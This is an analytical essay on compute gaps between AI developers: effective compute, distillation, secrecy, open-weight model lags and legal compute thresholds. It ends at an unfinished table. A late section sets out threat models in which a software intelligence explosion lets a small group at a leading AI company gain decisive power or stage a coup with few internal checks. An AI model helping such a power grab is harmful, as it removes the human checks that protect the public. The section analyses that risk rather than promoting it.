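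Diminishing returns alone are not enough for developers with less compute to catch up. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so each extra FLOP adds less than the one before. But a developer that keeps ten times the effective compute of its rival stays the same number of points ahead. If its hardware advantage keeps growing, its lead in points grows too.

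The same pair of models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Accuracy stops at 100%, but a developer can keep halving its error rate, though each halving takes about 90 times as much training compute. Fogelson and colleagues give another example based on METR's measure of the longest task an AI system can complete half the time. They start a leader and a meek developer together at GPT-4, in March 2023, and assume that the leader's task length doubles every seven months while the meek developer moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these results:

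| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Meek developer's success | Leader's task length compared with the meek developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 1.7× |
| 5 | 87% | 41% | 15× |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% | 210× |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 3,100× |

These figures are simplified illustrations, not forecasts. A programmer who checks an AI agent's work every four hours would hardly notice the difference between the two models by the fifteenth year, but a company that wants to hand over projects lasting months would notice it more every year. Even for the programmer, the gap is large in the fifth year, so the leader can be far ahead for a long time even if the two models eventually converge.

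Some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, have a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to reach many such thresholds eventually. In competition, however, the reward may depend on rank. A chess program on a phone can now beat the world champion, but the strongest program still tends to win a match between programs. AI developers competing for the same contracts, or racing to improve their own models, are more like programs playing each other. The meek-models argument is therefore more convincing about the spread of existing capabilities than about who will lead the field.

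### What a lag in methods is worth

Both theories start by assuming that developers have equal access to new methods, but leaders have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are a more recent example. AI could make access more unequal, because a developer with better models and more chips can run more and better automated researchers and keep their findings to itself. If some progress is still shared, secrecy only delays convergence on measures with an upper limit, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, but the delay may be long enough to matter.

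A simple formula gives the size of the leader's advantage in effective compute:

advantage = H × m^L

H is the leader's hardware divided by the follower's, m is the factor by which the compute multiplier grows each year, and L is the follower's lag in years. The follower's methods today are as efficient as the leader's were L years ago, so the leader's multiplier is now m^L times the follower's.

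Take two developers with equal hardware and a lag of half a year. If m is 10, the best guess for recent years in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the leader's advantage is 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic may now be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Progress 2.75 times as fast would raise m to 10^2.75, or about 560, and the same half-year lag would be worth about 24 times. The results vary widely with the starting estimate:

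| Assumed software progress | m | Advantage from a half-year lag | Software lead equivalent to ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the Epoch AI range | 2 | 1.4× | 3.3 years |
| Best guess | 10 | 3.2× | 1 year |
| High end of the range | 50 | 7.1× | 7 months |
| 3-fold a year, then 2.75 times as fast | 21 | 4.5× | 9 months |
| Best guess, then 2.75 times as fast | 560 | 24× | 4 months |

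The leader's 24-fold advantage holds only if the follower still needs six months to catch up. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the speedup, to about 2.2 months, the advantage falls back to 3.2-fold. How much the lag shrinks depends on what causes it. AI may not shorten it much if followers mostly wait for employees to change jobs or for a new model to study. AI could shorten it more if they spend the time rediscovering and testing the leader's methods, provided the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. A follower that gets no speedup would keep falling further behind. With m at 560 for the leader and 10 for the follower, the leader's advantage would grow another 56-fold in a year.

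The last column of the table shows how far better software could make up for a shortage of chips. A developer with a tenth of its rival's hardware needs a one-year software lead to match its rival's effective compute if m is 10, but only about a four-month lead if m is 560. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Faster software progress makes a hardware disadvantage easier to overcome, but only if the developer with fewer chips is ahead in software. That is less likely than the reverse if research needs a lot of compute for experiments.

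These figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real lead. The formula uses one multiplier for training runs of every size, although some gains grow with scale and so favour the developer with more hardware. It also assumes that all developers discover methods in the same order, but a follower may have useful ideas that the leader lacks.

Followers can also reach a given capability with less compute than the leader needed. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, reason that a follower should need fewer experiments and could put more of its compute into final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Followers can also distil from stronger models. The compute needed to reach a capability someone else already has may therefore fall faster than tenfold a year, as *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests.

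Using the measured delay between two companies' models as L in the formula would also be a mistake. Suppose two developers have identical methods, but one has a tenth of the other's hardware. If methods improve tenfold and both developers' hardware grows fivefold each year, the smaller developer reaches each level of effective compute about seven months after the larger one. Treating those seven months as a lag in methods would count the hardware advantage twice.

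### Whether cheaper training means fewer chips

The hardware ratio, H, can also change, because efficiency affects how many chips developers want to buy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 405B. After DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 drew wide attention, many commentators predicted that AI companies would spend less on chips, but Epoch AI argues in an essay that they will spend more.

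When a task takes half as much compute, a company needs more chips only if it runs more than twice as many tasks or makes each task more demanding. Economists call a rise in total use after an efficiency gain the Jevons paradox, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked it after DeepSeek's success. The Epoch AI essay argues that the comparison is weak, because most studies of modern energy markets find that better efficiency reduces total energy use. For AI, the outcome depends on how easily it can replace other things that people pay for, especially labour. If it replaces them easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), cheaper AI will take a larger share of the economy's spending.

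The essay's main evidence is that compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This refutes the claim that efficiency gains always reduce spending, but it doesn't show how much of the rise those gains caused. Developers had other reasons to buy chips, since larger training runs kept producing better models.

The effect on spending also depends on the kind of gain. DeepSeek-V3's changes to model design should help at the largest scales too, so they give leaders a reason to train bigger models. Distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper to copy, which gives leaders much less reason to do so.

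Compute spending has kept rising. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, as use grew faster than the cost of compute fell. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. If both paid the same prices, Anthropic's compute purchases would grow by only about a third a year relative to OpenAI's, far less than the 3.2-fold advantage a leader has over a rival whose methods are half a year behind.

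The history of ordinary computing shows how growth in spending on compute could end. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing infrastructure grew to about 1% of American GDP by 2000, then declined as a share of GDP, perhaps because most buyers already had what they needed. If buyers of AI reach that point, a method that halves the compute for each task will mostly reduce the number of chips companies need. Leaders would then have less reason to outspend their followers, just as the followers' models became good enough for most uses. Epoch AI argues that if AI can instead replace workers across the economy, spending on compute could rise from about 0.6% of American GDP towards the roughly 60% that now goes to labour.

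Financing does not seem to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes this from Anthropic's expansion, which required far more capital than the company's profits could supply. Chip production is harder to speed up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a sharp acceleration in chip output would require dramatic changes in the economy. If AI suddenly made software much more efficient, developers would have to apply the gain to roughly the hardware they already had.

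## Observed gaps between developers and how methods spread

The leading American developers have roughly ten times as much compute as the Chinese and open-weight developers behind them, but most estimates put their best public models only three to nine months ahead. Followers have kept up partly by copying methods and training on the leaders' outputs. In 2026, American companies and the US government began trying to stop them from training on those outputs.

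### Who has the compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI found an even wider gap for OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder said in November 2026 that the company "simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, 2026, *China’s AI financing gap*).

Estimates for whole countries show a similar gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven times as much. Rhodium Group estimates in *Examining China's AI Financing* that China invests 15% to 20% as much as the United States in AI infrastructure, and expects Chinese spending to double to $139 billion in 2026.

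China makes few advanced chips. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese developers therefore depend heavily on American chips, which they buy, rent abroad or obtain illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China.

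Shares of compute can change quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson shows in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70% of capacity is less than a year old, and a developer that added no chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*.

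Owning chips does not guarantee a lead. SemiAnalysis ranked Google only fifth among AI developers in July 2026 (台灣產經新聞網, *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五*, 2026). Google had agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips, with no right to take them back, and then ran short of chips for its own research. But by October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Developers with comparable hardware can apparently close a gap within months.

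### Private and shared methods

It is harder to compare developers' efficiency than their hardware, because they keep many of their methods secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated it from 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, and fitted the equation

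ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, which could come from secret methods, better data or stronger models to learn from. The model term is whatever remains. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. The period term rose by 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024, equivalent to a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency.

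Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, the lowest figure among the ten major developers. The estimates for OpenAI (about 10 times) and Anthropic (about 9 times) are too imprecise to show reliably that either had any advantage over small developers. The study excludes reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1.

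Private and shared methods mattered about equally in making small models more efficient. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached a score of 15% with a fiftieth of the compute that an early Google model needed. Private methods contributed 0.8 on the equation's scale and shared methods 0.7. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs, and part of the saving comes from leaving out the larger model's compute.

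Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, far more than to shared or private methods. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, extra compute added 2.9 on the same scale, shared methods 0.7 and private methods 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the rest of the equation predicted.

This result relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, which is eight times Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If the true figure were ten times lower, the contribution of compute would fall to 2.1, and more than half of GPT-4.5's unexplained shortfall would disappear. Compute was still the most important factor when the researchers excluded models with estimates of this kind.

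All of the measured shared progress came before mid-2024. Developers may have shared fewer useful methods after that, or progress may have moved into reasoning models. The data also end before AI did much of the research, so they can't show whether AI has made private methods more important.

### Three ways to close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders.

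A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a way to train models by trial and error that needs less compute. Followers can also try riskier ideas, because they lose less when a training run fails. But leaders can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expects that if either group invents faster, it will be the leaders.

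Developers can copy an advance quickly once they know it works. After DeepMind revealed the results of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used a few public details to build a similar system within seven months. It scored 80% for accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used about half the compute. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. According to an unconfirmed account, Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

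Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. Leaders also copy followers, which is easy when followers publish their models. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

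Distillation favours followers more clearly, because only they have much to gain from a rival's stronger model. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a graduate-level science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%, falling much further behind R1 in science than in mathematics.

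The compute saved varied just as much. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less compute on the science test and at least hundreds of times less on the mathematics test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities, though the evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training and so must account for only part of the saving.

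Distillation requires little data by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, if Anthropic's allegation of at least 10 million exchanges is correct. But a follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to train its model by trial and error, which takes compute and a large set of practice tasks.

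Epoch AI concludes that followers can narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably can't close it. It does not rule out an exception, such as another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

### DeepSeek and its rivals

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that nearly caught up with less compute. According to SemiAnalysis, its V3 model scored 94.1 on a composite of several tests in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 and nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks.

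Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25. The o1 estimate is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little compute. Epoch AI also warns that many claims about how cheaply DeepSeek trained R1 are overstated.

If the tenfold difference is real, general progress explains only part of it. R1 appeared 130 days after the first public version of o1. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, 130 days would account for a factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of about four must have another explanation, such as DeepSeek's own inventions, distillation, or OpenAI's willingness to spend more compute to be first.

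Epoch AI's later data allow better comparisons, because they combine compute estimates with scores on its capability index, the ECI:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | confident | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | confident | 140.8 |
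| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely | 148.2 |

DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Sonnet's release, with about an eighth of the compute. But OpenAI's open-weight model scored almost as high as R1 with similar compute. The scores are uncertain by several points, so there is no clear sign that DeepSeek was more efficient than OpenAI at that size. DeepSeek may simply have trained smaller models than the leaders did.

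DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about four points higher than the updated R1, with only 5% more training compute. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from better methods or data, but some of the data may have come from rivals' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said such training was not the only explanation for their progress.

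### How far behind followers are

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi's lag was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it, and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's parameters. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

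A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest that a follower achieves, and it grows by a day every day until the next release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists averages and results for particular skills, which give longer lags:

| Measure | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
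| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of Amazon Ergo, the strongest American one. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

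The lag looks longer on tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily to public tests, or the private tests may cover skills where their models are weaker. Other observers also give longer estimates. Wang puts Chinese developers six to nine months behind, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

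These differences greatly affect estimates of how well followers make up for having less hardware. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 5-fold a year and their methods improve 3- to 10-fold, so their effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold. A lag of four months then means a gap in effective compute of 2.5 to 3.7 times. A follower with a tenth of the hardware would have made up a factor of about 3 or 4, in line with Epoch AI's conclusion. With a lag of nine months, the gap would be 8 to 19 times, and the follower would have made up little or nothing.

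### Whether the lag has grown since AI sped up research

The lag has grown little on the general measures since late 2025, when METR's data suggest that progress at Anthropic began to accelerate. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months, or about 7 points on the ECI, to four months, or 8 points, in 2026. The release-day lags that Raschka lists for leading Chinese models fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are too few releases to establish a trend, but they give no sign that AI-assisted research has left followers far behind.

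Even if one developer stays the same number of months behind another, the capability gap between them grows when progress speeds up. The gap also changes abruptly when a leader releases a new model. In October, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model at the time (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

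The lag is longer in some forecasts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models because of tighter controls on chips and distillation. These controls are too recent to explain any change in the measured lag so far. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth comes from AI-driven research and how much from the controls.

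### Secrecy, withheld models and limits on distillation

When a developer keeps a method secret, followers take longer to obtain it. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers speed up. AI may make methods easier to keep secret. If automated researchers make more of the discoveries, fewer people need to know about each one, and a departing employee can take less to a competitor.

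Developers can also keep their strongest models for their own use. Followers can't distil a model they have no access to, and they may not know what it can do. The published lags miss this advantage because they cover only publicly available models. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the follower is seven months behind. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models in 2026, so the problem does occur in practice.

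Limits on distillation are now a political issue as well as a technical one. Anthropic has called on policymakers to disrupt Chinese distillation and tighten controls on advanced chips. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors. According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), the US government and American AI companies acted simultaneously against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation in November 2026.

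The effect of these limits on the lag depends on how much distillation has shortened it. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation explains why Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind since early 2025. On this view, each American release starts a new cycle of distillation, and without distillation the American lead might be much longer than seven months.

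But a steady lag is weak evidence of distillation, because a hardware gap alone can keep a follower a fixed time behind. The length of the lag is more informative. If followers are only four months behind, they are doing better than their hardware alone would allow, and distillation is one likely reason. A nine-month lag can mostly be explained without distillation.

### How methods still spread

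Staff moves spread knowledge even when companies publish nothing. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that a shortage of compute at Google contributed to the departures. Such moves help leaders learn from one another more than they help followers. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but higher pay and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to the United States, where most stay.

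Publication also spreads methods in both directions between leading and weaker developers. DeepSeek's release of R1 led several other Chinese developers to publish their own models, which anyone, including the leaders, could study. Publication helps weaker developers most, because the leaders may already know equally good methods. But developers may not keep publishing their models. Alibaba now keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from its earlier commitment to openness.

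Theft could have a larger effect than either. Stealing a leader's model would close the capability gap immediately, and unlike distillation, it would work on models the leader had never released. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would fall behind again at the leader's next release unless it had also stolen the training methods or could use the model to rediscover them.

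Finally, followers can use AI to speed up their own research. Many of the best coding agents are sold to the public, and a developer that can't buy American ones could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot sells for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If a follower's AI is only three months behind, the follower can expect most of the same help three months later.

How much AI helps a developer's research still depends on how many AI researchers and experiments the developer's chips can run. Parrack therefore argues that, as AI improves, research speed will depend increasingly on compute. Epoch AI likewise warns that AI-driven research could widen the capability gap between developers even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026, it judged this effect perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

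## What a large efficiency lead would be worth

An advantage in effective compute gives a developer power only if the developer can use it to do something that others can't do, prevent or soon copy. That might mean taking most of an industry's customers, breaking into a rival state's networks or seizing control of a government. The most worrying use is AI research, because a developer could use a private efficiency gain to run more automated researchers, and so extend its lead, without anyone else's help.

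### Why software gains could concentrate power

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) compares three ways AI could speed up its own development. A software intelligence explosion needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI and robots to build the chips and the factories that make them.

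| Explosion | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | about 50% | 10^12-fold | Owners of existing chips and algorithms |
| AI-technology | Making new chips (many months) | about 75% | 10^18-fold | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers |
| Full-stack | Building chip factories (years) | about 90% | 10^23-fold | The same owners, chip suppliers and much of industry |

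The probabilities are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict, and the ceilings rest on the same guesses as Forethought's other estimates. The last column does not depend on either. A company that needs better chips needs the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, any of which could refuse or set conditions. One that needs new factories also depends on mining, construction and energy, which would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. One that needs only better software already has everything it requires. Most AI chips and most leading developers are in the United States, so Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to start there. A large enough one could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

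How far ahead the front-runner could get depends on the pace of progress. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a normal year of progress is a tenfold rise in effective compute. The table shows how large an advantage a three-month lead would give at different rates of progress if both developers had the same hardware. It also uses the rule of thumb in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute produces a jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

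| Progress in one year | Advantage from a three-month lead | Share of a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 normal year | 1.8× | 8% |
| 3 normal years | 5.6× | 25% |
| 10 normal years | 316× | 83% |

Customers might barely notice a three-month lead at the recent pace, but it would be worth most of a model generation at the fastest pace in the table. The simulation reached that pace in 18% of runs, and every run assumes that AI has already fully automated AI research.

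But a follower that goes through the same software explosion three months later catches up three months after the leader stalls. Davidson and colleagues think it fairly plausible that an explosion would slow after about a 1,000-fold gain, and that further progress would then have to wait for better chips and new factories. In that case the leader would have a large advantage for a few months before needing its suppliers again. They also describe a faster scenario, with a gain of a millionfold or more, in which AI improves technology enough to shorten chipmaking delays too. The case for lasting concentration therefore depends on whether a leader could use a temporary advantage to gain something permanent.

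A coup is one way to do that, and Davidson and colleagues warn that the heads of the leading AI project could use AI to carry one out. People who seize power normally need many others to cooperate, any of whom can refuse or raise the alarm. Automating research would leave fewer such people inside an AI company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company needs far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few internal or external checks. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that if AI lets people attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise, fewer people are needed to cause political disruption. It adds that a small group might need only one such attack at the right moment.

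### How much of the chain has evidence

The evidence gets weaker with each step of the argument that a private efficiency multiplier would give a developer power. Developers clearly keep methods secret, but Mertens and colleagues could not reliably show that OpenAI or Anthropic got more out of its compute than small developers did. Developers also clearly use AI for their own research. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. If better software halved the compute needed to run each agent, the same chips could supply about 6.2 days.

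It is much less certain that the extra agents would speed up research in proportion. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled is the best evidence that AI labour speeds up a whole company, but part of that speedup had other causes.

Faster research is forecast to lengthen the lead over followers, but it has not clearly done so yet. Followers' average lag behind the best public models rose only from three months to four after Anthropic's progress began to accelerate. The lag could still grow because the acceleration is recent, and the true lead may already be longer if developers have stronger models that they have not released.

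There is hardly any direct evidence about the final step, from a technical lead to influence over others. A developer with leading models can win customers quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). But several developers grew quickly over this period, and nobody has shown how much of Anthropic's growth came from a lead in efficiency. Rapid sales growth also doesn't show that a developer could control a rival or a state.

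### Slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will transform society, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than the technology and will therefore set the pace of its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor liken AI to electricity and the internet, which they class as transformative but "normal" technologies.

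Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but clinical trials take years. A developer whose AI found a promising drug three months before a rival's did would begin trials three months earlier, but both would still have most of the wait ahead of them. Kapoor and colleagues think such delays could be shortened, and they want researchers to ask, for instance, what prevents computer simulations from replacing some of the testing. The more these delays shrink, the more a lead in capability would be worth.

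Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that an efficiency lead would quickly bring control of whole markets. It matters much less for things a developer can do by itself, such as running its own research, trading on financial markets or attacking a computer network, because no hospital or regulator has to change its procedures first. Forethought's argument is about research inside the company, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to it.

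Another reason Kapoor and colleagues doubt the research route is that they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They cite a small test in which expert reviewers rejected agent-written papers, and they plan to repeat it with newer models. If agents start to pass, that will weaken this part of their case but not their argument about slow adoption.

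### Rivals, suppliers and customers

Having several developers at the frontier also makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. In October 2026, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on one widely used index. According to the forum post on coups, there is no credible reason to expect other leading developers to stay far behind Anthropic's Mythos models, and comparable abilities should eventually reach open models. This spread would protect the world against a single dominant company, but it would also give more small groups dangerous tools.

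Even a clear leader would depend on others for chips, data centres and money. Huxiu, citing Anthropic's October filing, reports that the company had agreed to spend more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years. About half of that was committed to Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash, so it needs years of customer revenue to pay the rest of the $530 billion.

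Those customers could in principle restrain it by using its models less, since 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from charges based on use. In practice, existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. The longer a company builds its work around one developer's models, the harder it becomes to leave, so some of the dependence between them may eventually favour the developer.

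The cloud companies' influence comes mainly from contracts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, creates a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carry no votes except where the law requires them. A company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. The trust is formally a check on the founders, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. If Anthropic gained a decisive lead, a small number of people would therefore have a great deal of say over how it was used.

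Dependence on suppliers restrains a leader most when progress takes years, because the company then has to keep buying new chips. If a software explosion took only six months on chips the company already had, a supplier could do little to stop it by refusing to sell the next generation. The supplier would have to cut off machines already in use, which its contracts might forbid. Governments could act faster, since data centres are on their territory and depend on their electricity grids, but only if they knew the explosion was under way.

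A capability lead may also bring diminishing returns, most clearly on tasks where performance has an upper limit. On other tasks, a follower may be able to make up some of the gap by letting its model work for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve results as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. If a leader had a 24-fold advantage in effective training compute, the figure given earlier for a half-year lag during very fast software progress, a follower would need between 24 and about 780 times as much inference per task to match it. That could be affordable for a state or company that needs excellent answers to a few important problems, but it could be ruinously expensive for a service with millions of users, and it would not help a follower that needs as many automated researchers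 as the leader.

### Legal thresholds that lose their meaning

Some laws use training compute to decide which developers face extra duties. The European Union's AI Act imposes additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's AI safety law, which also considers a company's revenue, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to Ord. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26 FLOP, but his successor rescinded it.

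These numbers count raw FLOP, so the capability they stand for changes as software improves. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 a year later and 10^24 after two years. Slower or faster progress changes the timing but not the direction:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until the need falls to 10^25 |
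|---|---|---|---|
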